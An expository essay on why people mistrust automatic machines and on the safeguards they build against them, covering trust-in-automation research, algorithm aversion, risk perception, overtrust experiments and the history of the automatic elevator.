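# Mistrust of autonomous machines and the safeguards built against them

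## What trust, mistrust and safeguards mean in automation

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. Dishwashers, autopilots and programs that trade shares are all examples. People have accepted such machines for about two centuries, but have also insisted on ways to stop them, overrule them or keep a spare at hand. Steam boilers have safety valves, factory robots have red stop buttons, and airliners carry duplicate flight instruments. Some of this equipment exists because people mistrust the machine, and the rest because designers and regulators mistrust the people who run it. A train driver may faint, for example, or a press operator may reach in for a stuck part while the press is closing. A safeguard, in the broad sense, is any device, rule or person added to prevent or limit harm from a machine's action, whether the worry is about the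 machine or its operator.

In 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with a flyball governor, a pair of spinning weights that held the engine's speed steady without an operator at the valve. The engineer Sheridan, in *Automation*, dates the start of modern automation to about the 1940s, with a push from cheap computers in the 1960s and 1970s. Research on trust in automation came later. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it from Muir's 1987 model of trust in decision aids, through work by Lee and Moray in 1994, to the two papers that supplied most of the vocabulary. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the ways people use automation badly, and in 2004 *Trust in automation*, by the University of Iowa engineers Lee and See, tied those failures to trust.

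### Automation and autonomy

Engineers disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) quotes NASA's definitions, under which an automated system follows instructions that people prepared beforehand, while an autonomous one can achieve goals independently of external control. For example, a spacecraft that fires its engine at a programmed second is automated, but a Mars rover that finds its own way around rocks is autonomous, at least while it drives.

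*Automation and Autonomy* (Murphy, 2019), a set of slides for a robotics textbook, breaks the difference between the two into four aspects. A machine may execute plans or generate them. Its actions may be deterministic, with the same situation always producing the same action, or non-deterministic. Its model of the world may be closed, with everything that matters listed in advance, or open to things nobody listed. And it may work on signals, such as the voltage from a sensor, or on symbols, such as "pedestrian". Murphy treats these aspects as a blend, so a machine can be mostly autonomous on one and mostly automated on another.

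A rival view, in a text on uncrewed aircraft at eVTOL News, is that automation and autonomy differ only in supervision. A task is automated if something outside the machine, possibly another machine, supervises it, and autonomous if nothing does. By that test, even the flyball governor is autonomous. Robotics Through Science Fiction, a teaching site, calls it autonomous because it controlled steam engines without human intervention, but by NASA's test it is automation. One *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP) Working Paper* recommended that the panel leave autonomy out of its scope and draw up levels of automation instead.

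Supervision is the more useful test of autonomy for a study of safeguards, because what a person can do about a machine depends on whether anyone is there. The European Union's Machinery Regulation takes roughly this approach. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery with a mode that ensures all the essential safety functions in its area of travel and work "without permanent interaction of an operator". A driverless tractor would be an example. By this test, a machine is autonomous to the extent that it acts without a person's continuous control, and most machines are autonomous only for some tasks and some of the time.

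### Trust and reliance

Trust in automation is a person's expectation that a machine will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. This definition closely follows Lee and See's. Trust plays little part when the result is certain or nothing is at stake. Reliance is the act of leaving the task to the machine.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. For example, a visitor hears that a building's elevator gets stuck (a belief), feels uneasy about it (low trust) and decides to take the stairs (an intention). Then she remembers her suitcase and takes the elevator anyway (reliance).

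Operators' trust in an automated system does not always match their use of it. They may trust a system and still not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or because doing so is more trouble than it is worth. They may also use a system that they do not trust. Hobbs and colleagues note that people with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant whether or not they trust it. In a 1994 experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

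Some researchers use these words differently. A much-cited definition from management research describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than to a feeling, and Mehrotra and colleagues report that researchers still confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance. The distinction matters because the evidence on safeguards includes measures of both trust and reliance. For example, the fear of driverless cars that people report in surveys can change without a change in how many people ride in them, and the reverse is also possible.

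Lee and See also sort the grounds on which people trust a machine into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether people are using it for that. People can mistrust a machine on any of these grounds. The visitor may know that the elevator has stuck twice this month, have no idea what holds the car up, or suspect that the landlord bought the cheapest model. Trust that depends on one ground tends to be more fragile than trust that depends on several, though Lee and See take this finding from research on trust between people and apply it to machines.

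### Calibration, disuse and misuse

Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. By this standard, mistrust is sometimes correct, because a person who has no faith in a bad machine is well calibrated. Trustworthiness is how competent the machine actually is to exercise the authority it has, and a person can only estimate it.

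Calibration is harder than it sounds because trust has to match what the automation can do in the situation at hand. A car's lane-keeping system may work well on a dry motorway and badly in snow, so a driver with one general opinion of the car will be wrong on one of those roads. This driver lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which is trust that attaches to a particular function at a particular moment. They also describe resolution, the degree to which large changes in capability produce correspondingly large changes in trust. Professional operators learn some of this in training, but Janssen, Donker and colleagues point out in *History and future of human-automation interaction* that more and more users of automation have had no such training and often do not know the system's limits.

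Disuse is the rejection of automation that would have helped, as when a cook takes the battery out of a smoke alarm because it keeps going off over toast. Parasuraman and Riley describe false alarms as a common cause of disuse and trace many of them to designers' neglect of the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose an alarm makes 100,000 checks, and there is real danger in 100 of them. If it catches 99% of the dangers, it sounds correctly 99 times. If it also sounds in 1% of the 99,900 harmless cases, it gives 999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven is then real, even though the device is right in 99% of its checks. People may reasonably conclude that such an alarm is usually wrong when it sounds, and then they switch it off and lose the 99 real warnings too. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots have done this with critical alarm systems, and one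 pilot in a study they cite thought a single mistake would probably be enough.

Misuse is relying on automation where it is unfit. A driver who follows a navigation app down a farm track, past a road-closed sign, is misusing it. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for a day and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Both cases involve automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output, or its lack of warnings, even when other available evidence contradicts it.

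Misuse is easier to see than disuse. Investigators examine a ship's grounding, but nobody held an inquiry when the paper-mill operators mentioned by Lee and See rejected automatic controllers and their employers lost some of the equipment's benefits. Accident records therefore probably understate the harm from too little trust. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

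### The kinds of safeguard

Safety law often uses narrower terms. In *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations*, a guide from the American workplace-safety agency OSHA, primary safeguarding includes methods that keep employees from touching hazardous parts of a machine. The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) separates guards, which are physical barriers, from other protective devices. In the broad sense, safeguards also include rules and people, and seven kinds account for most of the cases.

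| Safeguard | What it does | Guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Stop control | Halts the machine; an emergency stop does so at once, outside the normal shutdown sequence | Mainly the machine |
| Interlock | Makes a dangerous action impossible until a stated condition holds, such as a closed door | Both |
| Dead-man's control | Stops the machine when the operator lets go or no longer responds | The operator |
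| Override | Lets a person cancel or replace what the machine is doing | The machine |
| Redundancy | Provides more components than the task needs, so that one can fail without loss of the function | Mainly the machine; also the operator, if the spare is a second person |
| Human monitor | Watches the machine and steps in when something goes wrong | The machine |
| Prior consent | Keeps the machine from acting until a person approves | The machine; also the operator, if two people must agree |

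Fail-safe design can be used in any of these kinds of safeguard. When a fail-safe system fails, it ends up in a harmless state. In a truck with air brakes, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a serious leak applies them. This method works only if a harmless state exists. A truck can stand still, but an airliner at cruising height has no such state, so its designers have to use redundancy to keep it flying after a fault.

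Real machines combine several kinds of safeguard. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if the driver loses control, or if the machinery receives a stop signal, detects a fault in a safety-related part, or receives no validation signal within a set time. The last condition is a dead-man's control by radio. Where safety requires it, a self-propelled machine must also have redundancy in the form of an emergency brake with a fully independent control. Where stabilizers or other parts must be in a particular position for safe travel, an interlock must make the machine's movement depend on that position, unless this creates other risks.

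The rules for autonomous mobile machinery reflect mistrust of both the machine and its human supervisor. If a machine has a remote supervisor, that person must be able to see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, before giving an order, and the machine must not run while the supervisory function is inactive. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor is giving orders, so that safety does not depend on the supervisor.

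### Why people build safeguards

Public fear is the most visible reason for safeguards. Passengers or neighbors who cannot judge a machine for themselves want to see some means of stopping it. Operators' doubts are a separate reason, because operators know the machine and may have watched it fail. They ask for overrides and may leave the automation switched off if they do not get them.

Accidents lead to safeguards more slowly, through law and liability. An injury leads to an inquiry, a rule or a lawsuit, and afterwards the employer pays for leaving the safeguard out. This can happen even without a specific rule. J. J. Keller's *Machine Guarding*, a page for companies that must comply with American safety law, notes that OSHA has no requirements on inspecting or testing emergency stops. But the agency does cite employers under its General Duty Clause, which requires them to keep workplaces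 free of serious recognized hazards. In March 2007 it cited an employer whose operator station had no emergency stop that would halt all the machine's dangerous motions.

Designers' mistrust of operators is the least visible reason for safeguards, because the result usually looks like ordinary engineering. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote that the classic aim of automation is to replace human manual control, planning and problem solving with automatic devices and computers. A designer with that aim tends to see the remaining human as another source of faults and to add devices to contain them.

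Most safeguards are meant both to reassure people and to prevent harm, but these purposes set different standards of success. A stop button meant to calm passengers can succeed even if nobody presses it for decades, whereas a dead-man's pedal, however reassuring, has failed if it doesn't work when a driver collapses.

### Four questions for any safeguard

Four questions can be used to compare safeguards as different as a boiler valve and a rule on weapons. Does the safeguard work when triggered? Does anyone or anything trigger it when there is danger? Does it act when it should not? Does its presence change how people behave?

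Whether a safeguard works is largely a matter of engineering, but faults are hard to notice because a safeguard is idle most of the time. A broken stop button looks the same as a working one until somebody presses it. Designers partly solve this by wiring stop and alarm circuits so that current flows all the time and a cut wire has the same effect as pressing the button. They rely on tests to find other faults.

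Whether a safeguard is triggered often depends on people. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* did not know that they had to take over. Nothing in the account suggests that they tried and failed, so they did not need a better override. Any safeguard that waits for a human decision has this weakness. An automatic trigger avoids it but depends on a sensor instead.

Unwanted action covers false alarms, needless stops and interventions that make matters worse. Avoiding it conflicts with triggering in time, because a more sensitive device misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley describe this as a trade-off that someone has to set. If it is set badly, people disconnect the device.

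Changes in behavior are the hardest to measure, because they can occur while the safeguard is working perfectly. In 1999 American railway regulators were discussing standards for Positive Train Control, a system that brakes a train automatically if its crew does not. They asked for a study of whether crews would rely on it too much or be distracted by it. *"Reliance" and "Distraction" Effects in PTC Automation* (Sheridan, Gamst and Harvey, 1999) examined this question. There is evidence of such an effect on the road. Janssen and colleagues cite a review which found that drivers with assistance systems were more likely to take up tasks unrelated to driving, which made them less aware of the traffic and worse at responding to alerts.

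## Why people mistrust machines that act on their own

People mistrust automatic machines for several reasons, only some of which concern how well the machines work. A plant operator may have watched the controls fail. A passenger may have seen no failure but dislike having no control over the vehicle, while a factory worker may expect the machine to work perfectly and take her job. A safeguard such as a stop button can reassure the passenger, but it does not address the worker's fear of losing her job.

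### Experience of errors

The most direct cause of mistrust is seeing a machine make a mistake. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Neville Moray conducted with Bonnie Muir and John Lee, who published the results in the 1990s. Volunteers ran a simulated milk pasteurization plant on a computer. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020), a thesis that repeats one of the experiments, describes the task. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that reaches between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurized. Hotter milk burns and is wasted, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible and can set the pump's speed by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

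Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), sometimes made a plant's pump run at the wrong speed and sometimes made its display show the wrong speed. In Jieun Lee's version, each error was either constant (10% too high) or random. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators who distrusted one function of a component also trusted its other functions less, but they did not extend this distrust to independent components. For example, an operator who noticed that the pump's display was wrong might also doubt the pump's control but would still trust a separate valve.

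In a 1992 study, whose design *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes, Lee and Moray measured how participants' trust changed from one trial to the next. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

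Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings in which trust on any trial depends on trust on the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a fault occurs. Because part of the previous trial's trust always carries over, a single fault has a lasting effect. If half of a drop carries over each time, a fall of four points is still a fall of two points one trial later, and one point after that. John Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that the effects of both brief and continuous faults spread over several trials.

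Researchers disagree about whether trust recovers completely. According to Jieun Lee's thesis, operators in the 1992 study regained some of their trust even while a fault continued, but not all of it. Some later studies found full recovery. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) describes work on automated driving in which drivers' trust dipped right after the car asked them to take over, then kept rising as they experienced more driving without errors. The findings may differ because a request to take over comes with a warning, whereas the pump in the 1992 study ran at the wrong speed without one.

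Yang and her coauthors tested these reactions with more frequent failures. Seventy-five people looked at a series of pictures and then tried to recognize them in 40 trials. In each trial, they chose between two pictures, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it failed. Its failures changed their trust more than its successes did. A failure also lowered trust more when the final answer was wrong, and a success raised it more when the participant's own first choice had been wrong. People therefore judged the aid partly by things other than its accuracy, including luck and their own performance.

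A sharp fall in trust after one failure can be rational. Suppose an operator thinks a new controller is either good, working 95% of the time, or poor, working 70% of the time. A success is only about 1.4 times as likely from a good controller as from a poor one, so it tells her little. A failure is six times as likely from a poor controller, so she would need about six successes to offset one failure. Similar reasoning may explain why Muir and Moray's operators cared about harmless faults, since a pump that has misbehaved harmlessly may later misbehave in a way that does harm.

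### Confidence in one's own ability

People who lose trust in a machine switch it off only if they also believe they can do the job better. In John Lee's second experiment, a statistical model combining operators' trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in their use of three automatic controllers. The biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes toward automation, so some people leaned toward manual control before anything in the plant gave them a reason to.

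*Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin, 2016) summarizes Lee and Moray's (1994) rule that people often forgo automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the automation. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a pump at 6 out of 10 after a fault. The one who rates her own skill at 8 will probably take over, while the one who rates his at 4 will probably leave the pump on automatic. A questionnaire that measured only trust would miss this difference. People can also judge a good machine correctly and still reject it because they overestimate themselves.

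Muir and Moray's operators kept the pump on automatic for only 11.67% of the time, compared with 63.9% in Jieun Lee's replication. The thesis suggests that the new participants lost confidence in themselves because they found manual control hard when they first practiced it. It also suggests that people in 2018 were more used to automation than people in 1989. Culture may also explain the difference, because all the participants in the replication were male students at a Japanese university.

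The replication also gives some reason for caution about the original results. Random errors in the display lowered average trust from about 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale, but the pump's control errors had no significant overall effect. Nine of the twelve participants knew there were errors but could not say how the control errors differed from the display errors, and a fault can hardly reduce trust if people do not recognize it. Muir and Moray had reported a high correlation between trust in the automation and use of it, but in the replication the correlation was only 0.31. Even that figure is less reliable than it looks, because it was calculated as if 324 ratings from nine people were independent.

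FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the published version of this work as a failed replication. That version, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), mainly challenges a theory about how trust develops. Muir and Moray had found that operators' trust depended at first mostly on faith, the expectation that the machine would cope with future situations. Later it depended on whether they could count on the machine as a whole, and finally on whether they could predict its behavior from moment to moment. In the replication, being able to count on the machine was the best predictor of trust throughout. The broader finding that visible failures lower trust does not depend on this theory, and Yang's experiment, which used a different task, supports that finding.

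It is unclear how far these results apply outside the laboratory, because the dairy was simulated and participants in the replication faced no penalty for bad results. Jieun Lee's thesis cites a study of professional rail operators in which predictability was an important part of trust, and suggests that operators of real systems cannot safely ignore minor errors the way students can.

### Judging machines more harshly than people

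People also seem to judge machines more strictly than they judge each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this tendency. In its five studies, participants watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. In some of the studies, the forecasts were of how well business students would do, based on their applications. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's.

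*Algorithm Aversion* reports that watching an algorithm make forecasts made people less confident in it and more likely to choose a human who forecast worse. This happened even among people who had seen the algorithm beat the human. Dietvorst and his coauthors attribute this to people losing confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

The algorithm had the better record, and many participants had just seen both records when they chose between the two forecasters. This weakens one possible defense of the double standard, that a human learns from a mistake while a fixed formula repeats it. Another explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. Jieun Lee's thesis cites research in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it when it turned out to be imperfect. An error is more surprising from a machine that a person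 thought could not make one than from a colleague she expected to be right most of the time.

Algorithm aversion may be costly for businesses. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) is about how even slight control over an algorithm's forecasts makes people more willing to use it. It cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. This does not prove that the algorithms were responsible, because well-run firms may be more likely to adopt them.

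Other experiments have found the opposite. Across the six experiments in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Researchers often measure this by asking for an estimate, showing some advice and seeing how far a revised estimate moves toward it. The result held for estimates about a picture and for forecasts of which songs would become popular and who would find whom attractive.

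The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, which fits Lee and Moray's rule about self-confidence. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on algorithmic advice less than ordinary people did, which hurt their accuracy.

These results conflict less than the names "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Dietvorst's participants turned against the algorithm mostly after watching it perform and make mistakes, whereas Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes before following its advice. People may think fairly well of an algorithm at first and quickly lose confidence in it once they see it err. That would also match the pattern in the simulated dairy.

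The kind of task matters too. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people use Google Maps and that millions of Americans let dating sites' algorithms suggest partners. Yet people hesitate to use algorithms for medical decisions and for tasks that seem subjective, and they prefer doctors who do not consult an algorithm. Some of this reluctance depends on what people know about the machine's record. A 2019 paper by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge claimed that people always prefer a human medical provider to an AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalyzed the data and found that this held only when the two had equal records. When participants knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred it.

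*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies by Qin and colleagues (2025), found that people tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than humans and when the decision did not need to take account of someone's individual circumstances. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer a person. This suggests that people have no general dislike of algorithms for a safeguard to overcome. A patient who thinks a diagnostic program is accurate may still want a doctor to review its advice because she doubts that it accounts for her particular case.

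### Loss of control and dread of unfamiliar risks

People accept much larger risks from activities they choose and control than from those others impose on them. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that the public would accept risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, roughly 1,000 times as great as those from involuntary activities with similar benefits. His method was crude, and later researchers questioned whether voluntariness was the cause. But such a difference would help explain why someone might drive a car without worrying but refuse to ride in a driverless one with a better safety record.

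The psychologist Paul Slovic asked people about dozens of hazards and, in *Perception of Risk* (1987), described two clusters of qualities in the risks. People see "dread" risks as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they harm. "Unknown" risks are new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Nuclear power scored high on both scales. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of annual deaths, but the public also considered how bad an accident could be.

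Slovic thought the public's view of risk had some merit. A technology that has caused few deaths may still be capable of a disaster, and past deaths are a poor guide to the risks of a machine that has only just come into use. His findings suggest that a good safety record will not be enough to remove mistrust of a new automatic machine; its users also have to become familiar with it and feel that someone can control it. Elevator passengers, for example, had never driven the car themselves, but they objected to losing the attendant who did.

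Rare accidents can attract a lot of attention for the same reason. The Associated Press feature *From Isaac Asimov to Aimee Mann, 'robophobia' plagues humans* (2017) notes that robots cause very few of the deaths in industrial accidents, but it describes in detail a 2015 case in which a robotic machine killed a 57-year-old technician at a Michigan car-parts plant.

An experiment on smart homes gives more direct evidence about control. In *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023), 324 people used an online simulation of a smart home. The system sometimes reversed what the user had just done, for example by turning off a light to save energy after the user had turned it on. Such conflicts made people less willing to accept the system, and they damaged trust and acceptance more at higher levels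 of automation. At lower levels, the system suggested actions or gave information and left the choice to the user. The experiment measured only first impressions of a simulation, so it cannot show whether people would get used to a real house that behaved this way. In the example, the light works as its designer intended, but the user mistrusts it because the designer's goal differs from hers, so more reliable equipment would not help.

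### Fear for one's job

Workers who fear losing their jobs to a machine object to its purpose, so they mistrust it more the better it performs.

The best-known opponents of machinery, the Luddites, were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Their quarrel was largely with employers, although people now use their name for anyone who dislikes technology. In Nottinghamshire, they attacked knitting frames, which had been in use for about two centuries. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings from cut pieces of cloth, hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship, and paid less than the customary rates. They often left other employers' frames alone. Trade unions were illegal at the time, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm later described such machine-breaking as a form of collective bargaining by riot.

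This account fits some Luddites better than others. In Yorkshire, the croppers, skilled workers who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth, attacked shearing frames because the machines could replace them. Their fear was reasonable, as the trade largely disappeared within a generation. But neither group complained that the machines were unpredictable or that nobody could stop them. The remedies they wanted were wages, apprenticeship rules and limits on the use of machinery, none of which an engineer could build into a frame.

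Many people still fear losing their jobs to machines, and this affects how they receive new ones. In the Associated Press feature, the roboticist Howie Choset of Carnegie Mellon University, who was then helping American manufacturers adopt robots, says this fear makes his task harder. He compares it to nineteenth-century worries about steam engines and argues that automation creates jobs through new products and processes. That may be true for the economy as a whole, but it is little comfort to a worker whose job disappears.

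### Robot stories

Choset also blames science fiction for some of the fear of intelligent robots. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, for example, artificial workers made from something like living tissue rise up and kill almost all of humanity, and their factory's managers have few means of stopping them. The play introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labor.

Isaac Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that an artificial being will turn on its maker, and he thought that plots based on this fear had become a bad habit. His own stories treat robots as engineering products with safeguards. Under his Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in 1942, a robot must not harm a human being, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. Asimov compared these laws to the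 hilt on a knife and the safety valve on a pressure cooker. Many of his plots show how the laws can go wrong, for example when two of them conflict.

The evidence that stories like these cause mistrust is weak. Choset offers an opinion but no data. The same article quotes an 18-year-old who found the film *I, Robot* frightening but fell in love with robotics after joining a program at his high school. Surveys that find a link between watching robot films and fearing robots would not show that the films cause the fear, because people who already fear robots may choose different films.

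Fiction is also probably not the original cause of this mistrust, since the Luddites were breaking frames in 1811, seven years before Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* and more than a century before *R.U.R.* Fiction may still affect how people imagine a machine out of control. Someone who pictures a rebellious robot may ask for an off switch, when the more likely danger is a faulty sensor that nobody has noticed.

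### What people say and what they do

Surveys show that mistrust of some automatic machines is widespread but rises and falls. AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks US drivers how they feel about riding in a self-driving vehicle. The share who said they would be afraid fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% at the end of that year, then rose to 73% in the spring of 2018, after a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In early 2025, 61% said they would be afraid, 13% said they would trust the vehicle, and the rest were unsure. Few of these drivers can have ridden in such a car, so most were reacting to news reports and their own expectations.

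The Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in November 2021 (10,260 people surveyed) to 52% in the summer of 2023 (11,201 people), after the release of ChatGPT, and was 50% in June 2025 (5,023 people). The question is about AI in general and its effects on daily life, so people who think the programs work well could still be concerned about jobs, false information or surveillance.

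Use has grown despite these worries. Pew found that the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled to 34% between the summer of 2023 and early 2025, while concern hardly changed. In April 2025, Alphabet said that its driverless taxi service, Waymo, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

People may still mean what they tell pollsters. Waymo operates in only a few cities, and the 13% of drivers who trust self-driving vehicles would be more than enough to fill its cars. To show that frightened people ride anyway, researchers would have to compare the same people's answers with their behavior. It is more plausible that people use AI despite their concern, because half of the population is concerned and a third has used ChatGPT, but these figures do not show how much the two groups overlap.

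### Too much trust

People have trusted machines too much in many cases, which is also hard to reconcile with the popular claim that they have never fully trusted them. Mehrotra and colleagues report that when computers began to give advice on complex decisions in the 1980s, early studies found that users tended to trust it even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant. Professional operators are prone to this automation bias too.

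Robinette and colleagues published an extreme example in 2016, an experiment that two of the researchers later described in a column for Communications of the ACM. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, in some versions making obvious mistakes on the way. While the participant filled in a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarms. When the participant came out, the robot pointed in a different direction from both the way they had come and a standard emergency exit sign.

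Ninety-five percent of the participants followed the robot or stood beside it. Some followed it even though a member of the research team had earlier apologized and told them the robot was broken again. Most said afterwards that they thought it knew more than they did, or that nobody could or would program it to lead people astray. The second reason again concerns purpose, but here it led to trust. Participants assumed that a robot in a public building must have good intentions behind it, and this assumption outweighed what they had just seen of its performance.

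The experiment shows that errors do not always destroy reliance, but it does not prove that people would follow a broken robot in a real fire. Some participants may have guessed that the emergency was part of the study, and people who volunteer for an experiment tend to cooperate with its equipment. The operators of the simulated dairy had practiced manual control for hours and could take over a faulty pump with some confidence. The participants in the evacuation were in an unfamiliar building with smoke in the hallway, so they may have trusted the robot's judgment more than their own. If so, Lee and Moray's rule implies that they would follow it, although Robinette's team did not set out to test this.

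People can also rely on a machine while openly suspecting it. The same column describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues, in which a robot waited at the locked door of a student dormitory and asked people to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when it was carrying food. Fifteen participants thought it might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway.

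The most dangerous examples of too much trust involve cars. Tesla warns drivers to stay attentive while its Autopilot system steers, yet the column cites many videos of people sitting in the back seat at highway speed. A better way to override the car would not help these drivers, because they could not use it from the back seat.

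## How visible controls helped the automatic elevator win acceptance

The elevator is a popular example of mistrust holding back an automatic machine. Push-button elevators that needed no operator existed by about 1900, but operators still ran the cars in many large American buildings in the early 1950s. The historical record only partly supports the usual explanation, which is that passengers were afraid and that a stop button, a telephone and a recorded voice eventually calmed them.

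### Otis's safety brake

Early hoists carried freight on an open platform, and if the rope broke, the platform fell with anyone on it. Elisha Otis, a factory engineer from Yonkers, New York, fixed a large steel wagon spring across the top of the platform and tied the hoisting rope to it. The pull of the rope kept the spring bent and held two iron teeth clear of the notched guide rails. According to American Heritage's *All Safe, Gentlemen, All Safe!* (2025), when the rope broke, the spring straightened and pushed the teeth into the notches, and the platform stopped after an inch or two. The brake was therefore fail-safe, like a truck's air brakes.

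In May 1854, Otis exhibited his hoist at the Crystal Palace, an exhibition hall in New York. He rode up on the platform and occasionally cut its rope. Elevator World's *Elisha Otis' "Improved Elevator"*, by the architectural historian Lee Gray, confirms this from a newspaper report of the time. But Gray found no evidence for two popular details, that Otis shouted "All safe, gentlemen, all safe!" and that the showman P. T. Barnum, president of the exhibition's association, paid him to perform.

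A brake like this does nothing visible in normal use, so without the demonstration a buyer would have had to take Otis's word that it worked. The demonstration's effect on sales is less clear. Orders flooded in, according to *Elisha Graves Otis*, a profile from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. But Elevator World's *Elisha Otis at Crystal Palace, Part 2*, also by Gray, puts total sales at 118 elevators by December 1859, or about twenty a year. In 1860, Otis's son Charles wrote in his journal that the business had "just managed to keep our heads above water".

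The brake also had weaknesses that the demonstration did not reveal. Albert Betteley, a Boston engineer with a rival device to patent, pointed out in 1859 that the brake would not help if the machinery failed somewhere beyond the rope. Friction on a broken rope could hold the teeth back until the car was falling fast enough to wreck them. Otis advertised that nobody had died on one of his elevators, while ten men had died in New York City in four years when ropes broke on other kinds. Gray thinks the advertisement leaves unclear how well the brake worked when it was needed.

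Faster elevators needed a different brake, because abruptly stopping a car moving at several hundred feet a minute would injure its passengers. In 1878, Charles Otis invented one that used a flyball governor, the device Watt had fitted to his steam engine, to detect a runaway car and bring it to a gradual stop. But accidents remained common. American Heritage cites a count of 2,671 people injured or killed in American elevators from 1909 through 1911, when operators ran most of the cars.

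### The popular account

*Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, Henn's 2015 report for NPR, tells the usual story of the automatic elevator. The driverless elevator appeared in 1900, and people hated it. They walked in, saw no operator and walked out to look for one. In September 1945, New York's elevator operators went on strike and kept about 1.5 million office workers from their jobs. Building owners demanded a change, so the industry set out to win over the public. Advertisements showed children pressing the buttons and grandmothers riding in the car. A soothing voice told passengers what to do, and nervous riders had a big red stop button and a telephone.

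There is good evidence that passengers were still uneasy in the 1950s. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a New Yorker reporter who visited the National Distillers Building in New York in 1954. Westinghouse had made the building's ten automatic elevators and fitted one with a system of tape recordings called the Phantom Voice. The magazine explained that the recordings were a temporary measure to help people accept self-service elevators, of which the public "remains leery". Owners were buying automatic elevators and paying operators to run them until the tenants had "become brave enough to do their own button pushing".

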